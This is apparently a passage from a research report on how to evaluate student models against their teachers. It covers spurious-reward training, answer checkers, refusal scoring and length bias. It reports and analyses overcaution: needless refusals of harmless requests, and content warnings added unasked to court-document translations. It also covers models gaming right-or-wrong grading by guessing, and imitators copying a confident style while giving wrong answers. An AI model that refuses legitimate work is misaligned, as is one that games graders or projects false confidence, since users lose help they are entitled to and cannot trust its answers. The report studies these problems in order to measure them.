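The starting score of 15.4% also needs a second look. On AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, Yang and colleagues' untrained student scored 21.5% and their ExOPD student 62.7%. In *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured untrained Qwen3-4B at 61.3% on the same test. The gap between the two untrained scores is so large that Li, Chen and colleagues almost certainly left thinking mode on. On the 2025 examination, they measured the untrained model at 48.8%, against 56.1% for the ExOPD student. So most of the student's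 rise from 15.4% to 48.0% may come from long reasoning that the model could already do with thinking mode on. The student's lead over the teacher is unaffected, because both ran in the same mode.

Li and colleagues also tried ExOPD on four new pairs of models, each a student and a copy of it trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over three mathematics competition tests.

| Student | Before training | Teacher | Ordinary distillation | ExOPD |
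|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 39.0% | 55.3% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.8% | 65.6% | 59.2% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.0% | 13.0% | 1.1% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.1% | 18.0% | 12.9% | 12.2% |

ExOPD scored below the teacher every time. However, ordinary distillation left three of the four students worse than when they started, whereas it roughly matched the teacher in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Something about the new setup therefore hurt both methods. One possible cause is that Li and colleagues trained for 500 steps, ten times as many as Yang and colleagues, who had warned that more steps could make the student generalize worse. In Li and colleagues' own runs on the first pair, ExOPD's scores at λ = 1.25 peaked by step 150 and then declined. Another possible cause is that three of the new teachers were only 3 to 6 points better than their students, compared with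 30 points in the original experiments, which left little useful change to extrapolate.

The rerun is good evidence that ExOPD is fragile, but it doesn't show that the original result was wrong. Showing that would require rerunning the original pair at 50 steps. *A Stronger Teacher Within* also trained its students with ExOPD and found it better than ordinary distillation on all four of its models.

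### When a stronger model supplies the feedback

A student with two teachers may surpass the weaker one by learning from the stronger. In a common training method, the student first imitates a demonstrator and then trains on the preferences of a *critic*, a model that picks the better of two answers. Many open models learned from GPT-3.5's demonstrations and GPT-4's preferences. When such a model did better than one trained on GPT-3.5's answers alone, the gain may have come from GPT-4 being the stronger teacher, though it was natural to credit the feedback stage.

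Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested a simpler explanation, that GPT-4 was just the better model. They gave several open models the same prompts and trained each in three ways:

- imitating GPT-3.5 on all the prompts;
- imitating GPT-3.5 on a tenth of the prompts, then learning from GPT-4's preferences on the rest;
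- imitating GPT-4 on all the prompts, with no feedback.

They scored each model by its win rate against an older OpenAI model on 805 instructions. Adding feedback after imitation of GPT-3.5 typically raised the win rate by more than 10 points. But imitating GPT-4 alone did as well or better with every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the preferences, the feedback stage added little or nothing. They found the same pattern when Claude replaced GPT-4.

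The evaluation should have favored the models trained with feedback, because the critic that trained them also judged them, using the same prompt. The models trained by imitation still performed comparably, so any bias the judge had towards models it had trained cannot explain the result.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate a likely reason with a simulation of 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The student's answers cluster around the 40th percentile and the teacher's around the 80th. Feedback on pairs of the student's answers helps the student choose its better ones, but it seldom writes anything as good as the teacher's typical answer, so the critic rarely has an excellent answer to reward. Imitating the teacher brings the student to the teacher's level. By the same reasoning, feedback could make a student better than its teacher if the student sometimes wrote better answers than the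 teacher did.

The choice of base model affected the win rate more than which model's answers GPT-4 ranked. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% when the ranked pairs included its own answers and 68.5% when they included Llama 7B's instead. Llama reached 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's. A feedback method that works on one student may therefore do little for another.

Sharma and colleagues caution against extending their conclusion to human feedback. Writing an excellent answer takes more effort than recognizing one, so people's demonstrations may be much worse than the best answers they can recognize. This could partly explain why Stiennon and colleagues' summarizer did better than its demonstrators, who were ordinary Reddit users. The equivalent control would train a student on summaries by skilled writers who had time to do them well.

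### Training on random and wrong rewards

Replacing the teacher's labels with random ones removes their information and leaves the rest of the training unchanged. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks the student's final answer and normally gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The researchers kept the algorithm the same and changed the rule for giving rewards. The student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, began at 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems.

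| When the student gets a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| It gives the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| It gives a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| At random, half the time | 21.4 |
| It puts any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Without this control, a reader would have credited the whole 29.1-point gain to the correct answers.

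The same rewards rarely helped models from the Llama and OLMo families, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods that use very little supervision, one learning from the model's own majority votes and the other from a single solved example. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed on the others. They advise testing any new training signal on several unrelated models.

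The algorithm GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Random rewards can have a consistent effect on the model, even though one would expect these changes to cancel out. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to *clipping*, a rule that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction and a token has a probability of 0.9. The bounds are then 0.72 and 1.08. Since no probability can exceed 1, clipping can restrict only decreases for this token. On balance, random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tended to do.

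Qwen2.5-Math-7B tended to write Python code in its reasoning, although it couldn't run it. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training on spurious rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. Even if every answer had contained code, with the same accuracy as before, overall accuracy would have been only 60.9%. The student trained on random rewards reached 70.8%, so training must also have changed something else, perhaps how reliably the student finished its answers in the expected format.

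If training only strengthens an existing habit, a prompt might do the same. Adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." raised the untrained model's score by 15.0 points. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised it by 19.4 points, to 68.8%. Training on correct answers added 29.1 points to the model's original score, but only 9.7 points compared with its score using the placeholder prompt. The second comparison may be slightly unfair to training, since the paper describes the prompt as one that gave unusually high scores on this test. A fairer comparison would use separate questions to choose prompts for both the untrained and trained models.

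Later papers disagree about why Qwen responds to empty rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the response to contamination, meaning test questions had appeared in the pretraining data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training switches Qwen from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. Its tests of the mechanism treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But this rule would also include questions the model got right because it had started to write more code or format its answers properly. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over possible tokens.

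Shao and colleagues' own results give some support to the contamination explanation. Random rewards raised the score on the 2024 AIME by 10.2 points. On the 2025 AIME, which appeared after the models' training data ends, the weak and spurious rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. The two exams are roughly similar in difficulty, so memorization probably accounts for part of the effect. Testing on questions newer than the model would help whichever of these explanations is right.

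Random controls can also strengthen a claim. Li and colleagues' method moves the student's internal activations beyond the teacher's, in the direction that reinforcement learning had moved the teacher. On one pair of models, copying the teacher's activations gave an average of 54.5%, going beyond them in that direction gave 56.4%, and going the same distance in a random direction gave 55.0%. These differences are small, but they suggest that most of the improvement depended on the direction and about a quarter did not.

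### Identical settings and answer checking

An untrained student is a useful baseline only if it is evaluated properly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked at seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared the scores reported for untrained models with Qwen's official figures and with standardized evaluations such as those in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). In most of the papers, the reported baselines were much too low. In quite a few, the trained model scored lower than the correctly evaluated untrained model.

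Chandak and colleagues list simple remedies: the right prompt format, a better way of finding the answer in a response, the recommended temperature, the same token limit for both models, and a few worked examples in the prompt. Mistakes in these settings affect the two models unequally because training rewards the student for answers that the researchers' checker accepts, while the untrained student still loses marks for format. Chandak and colleagues concede that it isn't entirely fair to compare a trained model with an untrained one that has worked examples in its prompt. But the examples are easy to add, so a method that claims to improve reasoning should raise scores more than they do.

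The answer checker alone can create an apparent improvement. *Correcting or Continuing?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy distillation on problems that the student tended to get wrong. In one evaluation, which used a short token limit and took the last number in each response as the answer, training seemed to raise the AIME24 score from 14.2% to 25.8%, a gain of 11.7 points. When the checker required a verified answer in a box, the same trained model's score rose by only 0.8 points, from 18.3% to 19.2%. These percentages fit four attempts at each of the 30 problems, in which case the gain shrank from 14 correct answers to one.

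The stricter rule raised the untrained student's score and lowered the trained student's. A last-number rule can raise a score by crediting a number that the model mentioned but never gave as its answer, or lower it by missing a correct answer that is followed by another number.

Token limits can distort a comparison just as badly. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the untrained student scored zero because its reasoning was cut off before it reached an answer. A student that had only learned to write less would then seem to have improved at mathematics. If the trained student's answers were also cut off, both would score zero and a real improvement would go unnoticed. A simple check is to count how many of each model's responses end at the limit.

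Leaked answers also inflated apparent gains by 10 to 20 points in some experiments. These experiments trained a model to rewrite the problems in a more helpful form, and some of its rewrites contained the answer.

With boxed answers and a limit of 16,000 tokens, none of the distillation methods improved the student on AIME24, although training brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. Yang, Zhang and colleagues checked that their code worked by using it to train a weaker student on grade-school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 problems. Such a *positive control* matters whenever the finding is that a method does not work. Reproducing Yang, Liu and colleagues' result would have been a positive control for the ExOPD rerun.

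The amount of computation allowed per question also affects the comparison. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, built a teacher that called Qwen3-1.7B 85 times per problem, with some calls proposing solutions and others combining them. This teacher solved 43.6% of competition problems. A student of the same size, trained on records of this process but answering in one pass, leveled off at about 36%. A student with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. If a paper compares its student with a single call to the teacher, allowing the teacher several calls might reverse the result, so the paper should report how much computation each score required.

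*A Stronger Teacher Within* gives the teacher more computation than the student. Its models are *mixtures of experts*, in which only some parts of the network process each token, and the teacher uses more of those parts. The students that surpassed their teachers therefore did so with less computation, which makes their lead more impressive.

### The strong ceiling and PGR

Surpassing a teacher is different from benefiting from one. *A Stronger Teacher Within* also trained each student without the teacher, using reinforcement learning on correct answers with the same budget. This baseline is the closest equivalent here to a strong ceiling. The table gives averages for mathematics.

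| Student | Trained directly on correct answers | Trained by the teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 34.9% | 36.2% | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.2% | 59.3% | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 53.3% | 59.8% | 6.5 |

So the Qwen student, which only matched its teacher, benefited more from having one than the DeepSeek student, which surpassed its teacher.

A strong ceiling is the score one method achieved with correct answers, so a student can exceed it, as all three students did. A poorly trained ceiling model makes a student look better than it is. In the earlier example (teacher 60%, student 70%, ceiling 80%), a ceiling model that reached only 75% because nobody tuned its training would raise the PGR from 0.5 to 0.67 with no change in the student.

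PGR becomes unreliable when the teacher and the ceiling are close together. Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 64%. The denominator is 4 points, so each point of error in the student's score moves the PGR by 0.25:

- a student at 61% has a PGR of 0.25;
- a student at 62% has a PGR of 0.5;
- a student at 63% has a PGR of 0.75.

On a 100-question test, each of these students differs from the next by one question. Errors in the other two scores also matter. If the student scores 62% and the teacher's true score is 61%, the PGR is 0.33 instead of 0.5. With a ceiling of 90%, a one-point error in the student's score would change the PGR by only 0.03.

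Averaging PGR over several tasks can make this worse, because the tasks with the smallest gaps have the most influence. For example, a teacher might score 60% on each of two tasks. On the first, the ceiling is 64% and the student reaches 66%, for a PGR of 1.5. On the second, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 63%, for a PGR of 0.1. The average PGR is 0.8, which suggests that the student nearly reached its ceiling, but it gained only 9 points across both tasks against a combined gap of 34, or 0.26.

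Keeping only the difficult questions might enlarge the denominator. Yang, Zhang and colleagues divide the student's gain from training by its gain from seeing a full worked solution, a ratio similar to PGR. On 800 problems, the student already scored 89.6%, and seeing the solutions added only 3.9 points. On the 116 problems it did not reliably solve, the solutions added 26.9 points.

Using only the 116 selected problems gives the ratio a larger denominator, but doesn't make it less sensitive to a single problem, because each problem also counts for more of the score. One extra solved problem adds 0.125 percentage points out of 800 problems and 0.86 out of 116, and it moves the ratio by 0.03 in both cases. The smaller set does remove chance errors on the 684 easy problems. But a student will tend to do better on a second attempt at problems chosen because it failed them, even without training,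 so the untrained student has to retake them before anyone compares it with the trained one.

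## Refusals and abstentions

Even with identical settings and a reliable answer checker, researchers have to decide how to score a model that gives no answer. The model may *abstain* because it does not know, or *refuse* for safety or policy reasons. Many tests count both as failures, which favors a student that declines less often than its teacher.

Abstentions and refusals need different scores, because the value of an abstention depends on how bad a wrong answer would be, while that of a refusal depends on whether a model should fulfil the request at all.

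### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The paper compares two similar hypothetical models, and the one that always guesses scores higher than the one that indicates when it is unsure.

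Guessing where the teacher abstains can give a student a large advantage on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a teacher leaves 30 of 100 four-option questions blank. A student that knows as much as its teacher but guesses on those 30 will get 7.5 right on average. That is several times the 2.0-point lead ExOPD's student had over its teacher in mathematics.

Kalai and colleagues checked how ten popular benchmarks are scored. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, has a language model rate each answer from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. Several of the benchmarks also use language models to check answers, and these checkers sometimes accept a wrong guess, which slightly raises the expected score from guessing.

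Training can also teach a model to guess rather than abstain, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually rewards an abstention no more than a wrong answer. If the teacher had learned to admit uncertainty, this training could remove that habit from the student while raising its accuracy. Telling the student to abstain when unsure may not undo this. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

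### Choosing a penalty for errors

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school examinations do. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right and c the cost of an error. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × c

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only if this is positive. Now suppose we want the model to answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t. At exactly p = t, answering and abstaining should be worth the same, so t − (1 − t) × c = 0, which gives

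c = t / (1 − t)

The penalty for an error is one point at a threshold of 50% and nine points at a threshold of 90%. Ordinary grading corresponds to a threshold of zero.

For example, suppose a teacher answers 70 of 100 questions and gets 63 right, while its student answers all 100 and gets 66 right.

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Teacher (63 right, 7 wrong) | Student (66 right, 34 wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
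| 0 | 0 | 63 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 56 | 32 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 42 | −36 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | −240 |

The student has three more right answers than its teacher and 27 more wrong ones, so it leads by 3 points on accuracy but trails by 24 when each error loses a point. The two models tie when the penalty is a ninth of a point, which corresponds to a threshold of 10%. The student is therefore the better choice only for someone who would want an answer with a 10% chance of being right.

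Answering more questions can also be a real improvement. If the student had got 88 right and 12 wrong, it would score 76 to its teacher's 56 when each error subtracts one point.

Applying the penalty after the test isn't quite fair, because neither model was told that errors would lose points. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the prompt. (They give the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.) A student that guesses under ordinary instructions might abstain sensibly when the prompt states the penalty. Running both models at several thresholds would show whether it does. As the threshold rises, a model that can judge its own confidence should answer fewer questions and make fewer errors.

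Kalai and colleagues accept that any particular threshold is arbitrary, since a wrong answer does more harm in medicine than in a trivia quiz. But they argue that stating a threshold makes the grading fair, even if someone chose it at random. They point out that without a stated threshold, no model will be best in general unless it is always right.

Another control is to plot accuracy against the share of questions answered, which avoids choosing a threshold. This requires a measure of the student's confidence, such as the probability it assigns to its answer. We can rank the student's 100 answers by confidence and keep the top 70. If 63 of those are right, the student is as accurate as its teacher when answering the same share of questions. If only 50 are right, the student's confidence is a worse guide to which questions it can answer correctly than the teacher's abstentions are. We can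 also make the teacher guess on the 30 questions it left blank, where just three correct guesses would bring its score level with the student's.

The plot is safer than a single accuracy figure for the questions each model answered. That figure is 90% for the teacher and 66% for the student, but a model could reach 100% by answering one easy question and leaving the other 99 blank.

These methods all sort responses into right, wrong and abstained, a scheme that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge is incomplete. A model might say that a birthday is "sometime in autumn", which is true and somewhat useful but earns no credit if only an exact date counts as correct. If the teacher gives a partial answer like this and the student names a date, the rule for scoring partial answers could determine which model scores higher, so researchers should set that rule before they see the results.

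### How users and LLM judges score refusals

Win rates can also favor a student that declines less often. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two models and vote for the better answer. Pasch trained a classifier to distinguish *ethical refusals*, which cite harm, law or propriety, from *technical refusals*, which cite a limitation such as no access to current prices. Technical refusals overlap with what this report calls abstentions. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons against ordinary answers.

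A second paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), gave the same pairs to two LLM judges. Ethical refusals won 31% of comparisons with GPT-4o as the judge and 27% with Llama 3 70B, more than three times their win rate with users. Part of that increase is because users declared ties much more often than the judges did. The table uses Pasch's win and loss rates and leaves out ties.

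| Share of decided comparisons won | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Technical refusals | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusals | 14% | 38% | 32% |

The judges penalize ethical refusals much less than users do, but penalize technical refusals almost as much. The gap on ethical refusals remains after adjusting for response length and similarity to the prompt. With those adjustments, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. Pasch suggests that models trained to decline harmful requests score a refusal as good behavior, but could not check this without access to the judges' training.

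A student that refuses less than its teacher will therefore gain more from user votes than from GPT-4o's verdicts. If the two are evenly matched when both answer, but the teacher refuses 10% of prompts and loses 90% of those comparisons, the student's win rate is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90% = 54%, although its answers are no better. The artifact matters most on tests made up of sensitive prompts and would be smaller on everyday ones. Ethical refusals made up only 2.7% of the responses in Pasch's data, and at that rate the student's win rate would be about 51%.

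User votes are also a poor guide to whether a refusal was justified, because the person voting is the one who made the request. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flags unsafe content. Refusals on ethical grounds won 11% of the time on flagged prompts and 7% on the rest, so users rarely preferred a refusal even when there was a good reason for it. But the filter flagged only 30% of the prompts that models had refused on ethical grounds. The unflagged prompts included jokes and questions about cheating in video games, so many of the refusals were probably needless.

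The wording of a refusal also matters. Among ethical refusals, those one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 points higher. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants reacted worst to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. How the model responded also affected their views of what was ethically appropriate far more than the user's intent did. A student could therefore win more votes by declining the same requests more gracefully.

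Some companies measure success by whether users keep talking to a model, which may also favor a student that refuses less. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated the effect of refusal itself by comparing cases where the same model answered and refused nearly identical prompts. Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. In one of those six, the estimate was that users continued more often after a refusal. Kireyev attributes this to persistent users retrying the request, and a longer conversation can be a sign of frustration as well as satisfaction.

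### The Constitutional AI comparison

The instructions given to raters can affect a comparison as much as the raters' preferences do. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a model to be harmless without human labels of which answers were harmful. The model first criticized and rewrote its own answers to harmful requests, following a short list of written principles. Then a model compared pairs of answers according to those principles, and its choices became the training signal for harmlessness. Labels for helpfulness still came from people.

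Bai and colleagues compared this AI-feedback model with a human-feedback model, whose harmlessness labels also came from people. Crowdworkers talked to the models, saw two answers at each turn and chose one. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, ratings based on wins and losses, as in chess. The AI-feedback model scored significantly higher for harmlessness. A memo by Anthropic (2023) called the result a "win-win situation", with a model more helpful and more harmless than one produced by standard training.

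The crowdworkers were instructed that, if two answers were similarly harmless, they should prefer the more thoughtful and open one to the more evasive one. An answer that declined and explained why would therefore beat "I can't answer that".

The human-feedback model was trained on labels from earlier work, in which the researchers simply asked workers to choose the more harmless answer. Bai and colleagues think this probably produced a lot of data favoring evasiveness, but the test penalized evasive answers. The AI-feedback model came from a project that set out to eliminate evasiveness, and the paper describes it as "virtually never evasive".

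Bai and colleagues suspect that the new instruction lowered the human-feedback model's harmlessness score and raised that of a third model, which had trained on helpfulness alone. This would explain why those two models were closer than in earlier work, and why the human-feedback model's harmlessness score fell late in training, when the model was probably becoming more evasive. By the same reasoning, the instruction must have widened the AI-feedback model's lead, though the paper does not estimate by how much. The raters had also changed, from mainly Upwork and MTurk workers for the training labels to Surge AI workers for the tests.

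A follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), shows that a rule about evasiveness can reverse a ranking. One of the three models it compared was trained on AI feedback about what was good for humanity, with no helpfulness labels, and became evasive as training went on. That model was the most harmless of the three on an absolute scale, where a language model predicted how harmful people would rate a conversation from 0 to 4. But late in training it did worse in harmlessness comparisons by crowdworkers, who had the same instruction to penalize evasiveness. The paper attributes the discrepancy to how the two measures treat evasive answers.

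The original result is good evidence that Constitutional AI can produce a model that declines harmful requests without being evasive. It is weaker evidence that AI labels teach harmlessness better than human labels do, because the two sets of labels were also produced under different instructions. Bai and colleagues limit their claim accordingly in the introduction, writing that crowdworkers preferred the new model to those trained with "previously collected" human labels. A fairer test would collect new human labels under the new instruction, train another human-feedback model on them and repeat the comparison. Both models should also start reinforcement learning from the same point. In the original comparison, the AI-feedback model had already trained on its own rewritten answers.

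### Is an evasive answer a fault?

A defender of the comparison could reply that raters *should* penalize evasiveness, because a needless refusal is a fault. Bai and colleagues similarly argue that an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but completely useless, and that a model that explains its objections is more transparent. The instruction was also only a tie-breaker, so an evasive answer should still have beaten a harmful one.

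This is a good reason to measure evasiveness, but not to include it in a harmlessness score. When two answers are equally harmless, raters who prefer the one with an explanation are judging it more helpful or more open. The tie-breaker also matters more as models become safer, because more comparisons are ties on harm. If neither of two models ever gave a harmful answer, the tie-breaker would determine the whole difference between their scores, which would still be labeled "harmlessness". Raters could instead judge separately which response is less harmful and which is less evasive.

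The reply also depends on the request. Declining to explain how to poison someone is not a needless refusal, but declining to explain how to kill a computer process is. Any score that treats all refusals alike, as good or as bad, will get one of these wrong. The remedy is to decide beforehand which requests a model should refuse, then count answers and refusals separately for each group. Here is an invented example with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones:

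| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90 | 70 |
| Harmless requests answered | 80 | 98 |
| Total answered | 90 of 200 | 128 of 200 |
| Total handled correctly | 170 of 200 | 168 of 200 |

If every refusal counts as a failure, the student leads its teacher 128 to 90. Counting correct decisions instead gives a near tie, but hides that the student answers 30 harmful requests and the teacher only 10. The number of correct decisions also depends on the share of requests that are harmful. If only 10 of the 200 were harmful, the same rates would give the student about 193 correct decisions and the teacher 161.

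The separate rates for harmful and harmless requests do not depend on the mix of the two, so a paper should report both. Improvement on one often comes with losses on the other, since safety training tends to increase refusals of harmless prompts too, as Kim and Kumar (2026) note in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. The student in the example does better than its teacher on harmless requests and worse on harmful ones, so whether it is better overall depends on how much worse it is to answer a harmful request than to refuse a harmless one. Prompting the teacher to refuse less often could show whether the student has better judgment or is just more permissive. If the teacher then also answers 98 of the harmless requests and refuses 70 of the harmful ones, the student has learned only what a prompt could provide.

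Researchers also need to separate refusals from answer quality. They can compare the student and teacher on harmless requests that both answered, and report each model's refusal rate alongside the results. If the student wins overall but not on these shared requests, its lead comes from answering more often.

### Tests of over-refusal

Several tests directly measure *over-refusal*, which means refusing harmless requests. XSTest has 250 handwritten prompts that look unsafe but aren't. Current models have largely solved it, so it can no longer separate a good student from a good teacher. OR-Bench has more than 80,000 automatically generated prompts of the same kind, including a harder subset that current models still refuse. A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on either test, so each result needs to be paired with a result on harmful prompts.

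Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* that choosing difficult prompts by which ones models refuse ties a test to those models. If the teacher was one of them, the test would contain prompts selected because the teacher refused them, and even an identical student might appear to do better on a fresh attempt.

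The researchers selected prompts for their own test by content. Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models to translate and summarize rulings, some of which describe sexual and violent crimes in detail. The researchers took the 100 most severe passages from a pool of public rulings and turned them into 5,200 translation and summary requests in four languages. All the requests are legitimate, so every refusal is an error.

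| Model | Refusals, summaries | Refusals, translations | Disclaimers, summaries | Disclaimers, translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |

Gemma added a content warning to more than a quarter of its translations, which is a serious defect in a court document, even though it did as well as Qwen on refusals. A student trained to stop refusing might also add such warnings, and a test that counted only refusals would still give it a perfect score.

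Refusal rates also varied with language. Llama refused 1.9% of translations into German and 13.6% of those into French, so an English-only test could rank two models differently from a test in the languages their users speak. Wuhrmann and colleagues sent every request three times and attributed 27% of the variation in the models' behavior to random sampling. Testing each prompt only once could therefore make a student appear to have lost an unwanted behavior that it merely didn't show in that sample.

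### Detecting refusals reliably

All of these controls depend on recognizing a refusal. The simplest way is to search for phrases such as "I can't help with that", but models use the same phrases for other reasons. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) asked models to repeat texts on various topics and used a list of phrases to find refusals. In the first round of data, this method found 166 refusals by GPT-4.1, but in 103 of them the model's stated reason was the length of the text.

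Phrase matching can also miss refusals. DeepSeek's service sometimes returned an error code with the message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. A program that discarded failed requests would not count these refusals, so the model would appear to refuse less often than it does.

LLM judges usually do better than keyword matching, as they did in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), where the task was to edit social media posts. To save effort, *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) uses keywords for the clear cases and a judge for any response that contains both refusal wording and a substantial amount of other text.

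The judge needs a precise definition of refusal, because models sometimes say they are refusing and then provide what the user asked for, or say they are complying and then don't provide it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, therefore classify a response by what it provides, regardless of whether it is worded as a refusal. Two of the researchers labeled 100 responses by hand, and the LLM judge agreed with the final labels on 95.

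The three judges in the Swiss study agreed almost perfectly about refusals, but the two detectors in Kireyev's study, which used other data, agreed on only 89% of responses. If two detectors disagree on 11% of responses, a five-point difference in refusal rate between student and teacher could depend on which detector the researchers chose.

Errors in detecting refusals are most damaging when they affect one model more than the other. Training often changes how a student words its refusals, so a detector developed on the teacher's responses may miss the student's. A student that has only learned to say "I'd rather talk about something else" may then appear to have stopped refusing. Researchers should check the detector against hand-labeled responses from each model separately.

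## Length and style

Length and presentation can affect a judge's choice between the student's answer and the teacher's. Judges have some reason to consider these features, since an answer that covers more of the question is usually longer, and style is much quicker to assess than accuracy. But a student can learn to write long, polished answers without the quality that usually goes with them.

The models that Gudibande and colleagues trained to imitate ChatGPT did this. The table compares an untuned open model with one trained on 150 million tokens of imitation data. The last column compares ChatGPT's answer with a second answer from ChatGPT, which shows roughly how close an imitator could get.

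| Resemblance to ChatGPT's answer | Untuned model | Imitator | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as rated by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The imitators' knowledge did not improve in the same way. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, a 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after broad imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31. In one example, a user asks how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. The imitator, like ChatGPT, gives an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its explanation is completely wrong.

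In Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance*, people and language models rated deliberately flawed answers. They gave answers with factual errors higher ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, measured how much each kind of flaw affects LLM judges' scores. They took a model's answers to the 500 prompts in the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark, altered every answer in the same way, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

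| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The compressed answers may have lost useful explanation, although the instructions were to keep every factual claim. Even so, a penalty for brevity almost five times as large as the penalty for a serious error is hard to justify. Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to rate style, correctness and other qualities separately. Across models, style ratings correlated at 0.999 with overall scores, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This evidence is weaker because each judge rated both the separate qualities and the answer overall, so a good overall impression could have raised the style rating.

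### How training amplifies the preference

A slight preference for long answers can have a large effect once a model trains on it. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning with reward models fitted to three sets of preferences. To measure how much of the gain came from length, they grouped answers by length and compared rewards before and after training within each group.

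They also replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length, which was longer than the student's usual answers. The win rates below are against the student before reinforcement learning, with OpenAI models as judges.

| Preference data | Average length before and after normal training (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, normal training | Win rate, length-only reward |
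|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, human ratings | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions, user upvotes | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
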